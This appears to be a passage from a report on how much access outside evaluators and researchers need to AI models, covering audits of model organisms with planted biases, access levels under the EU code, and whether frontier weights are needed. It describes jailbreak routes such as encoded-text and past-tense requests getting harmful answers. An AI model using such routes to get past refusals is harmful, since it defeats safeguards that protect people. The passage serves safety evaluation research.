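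The best black-box tools in this experiment needed more access than a chat window gives. They made the model continue raw text without the usual chat format, write the user's next message, or carry on from an opening the investigator had written. The agent also often failed to use good evidence from its tools, so a more capable investigator might benefit more from access to the model's internals. The agent succeeded if it named the behaviour, which is easier than finding the cause.

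*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that mentioned their planted bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. This is less encouraging for the study of jailbreaks, because a model may well mention a bias but is unlikely to mention which examples its refusal training left out, and probably cannot reliably identify them.

Regulation has so far been vague about how much access evaluators should get. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues matched three levels of access to phrases in the code and suggested when each might be suitable.

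| Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in ability |
| White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

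Evaluators usually got only black-box access, limited information and days rather than weeks for testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access" but doesn't specify when each form of access is necessary.

An evaluator may need the refusal data more than the weights to explain a jailbreak, but can solve some of the practical problems without either. Charnock and colleagues say black-box access can be used to query a model with its classifiers switched off, or a version of it that doesn't refuse. Either would help to distinguish the filter's effects from the model's. They also recommend keeping access to superseded models so that others can repeat an experiment on the same model.

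Companies worry that wider access would leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, or having them work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to make remote access both secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit.

### Whether this research needs frontier models

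The claim that safety research needs frontier models (the most capable at the time) can mean that researchers need to query them or that researchers need to inspect the models' internals, and the arguments for the two are different.

Some failures can't be found without querying a frontier model. In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to requests in encoded text, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode them. A researcher who could use only the weaker model might reasonably have concluded that encoding posed little danger. Wei and colleagues found the problem by querying GPT-4, without access to its weights.

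Smaller models can also be poor substitutes for larger ones even when they understand the task. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 answered almost the same share of Jordan's direct questions (29.8% and 29.3%), but the larger request made Haiku less compliant and Opus more compliant. Someone who tested only Haiku would have got the direction of the effect wrong for Opus, Anthropic's best model.

To test a cause in training, a researcher needs a model that they can train with and without the relevant refusals. A model used to study encoded text must be able to read the encoding, but it doesn't have to be the best available at anything else. For failures that small models share, such as the failure on past-tense requests, an open model with a few billion parameters may be enough. Researchers could therefore use the open replications that Wei and colleagues asked for to answer many questions about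 cause without frontier weights, provided that they then query the frontier models to check whether the predictions hold there too.

Researchers need frontier weights more when they are asking whether a large company's training has changed how refusal works internally. OpenAI trained Astra against large numbers of automated attacks, but nobody can tell from its responses whether recognising harm is more closely linked to refusing in Astra than in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Only OpenAI's own staff, or outside evaluators with white-box access to Astra, could find out.
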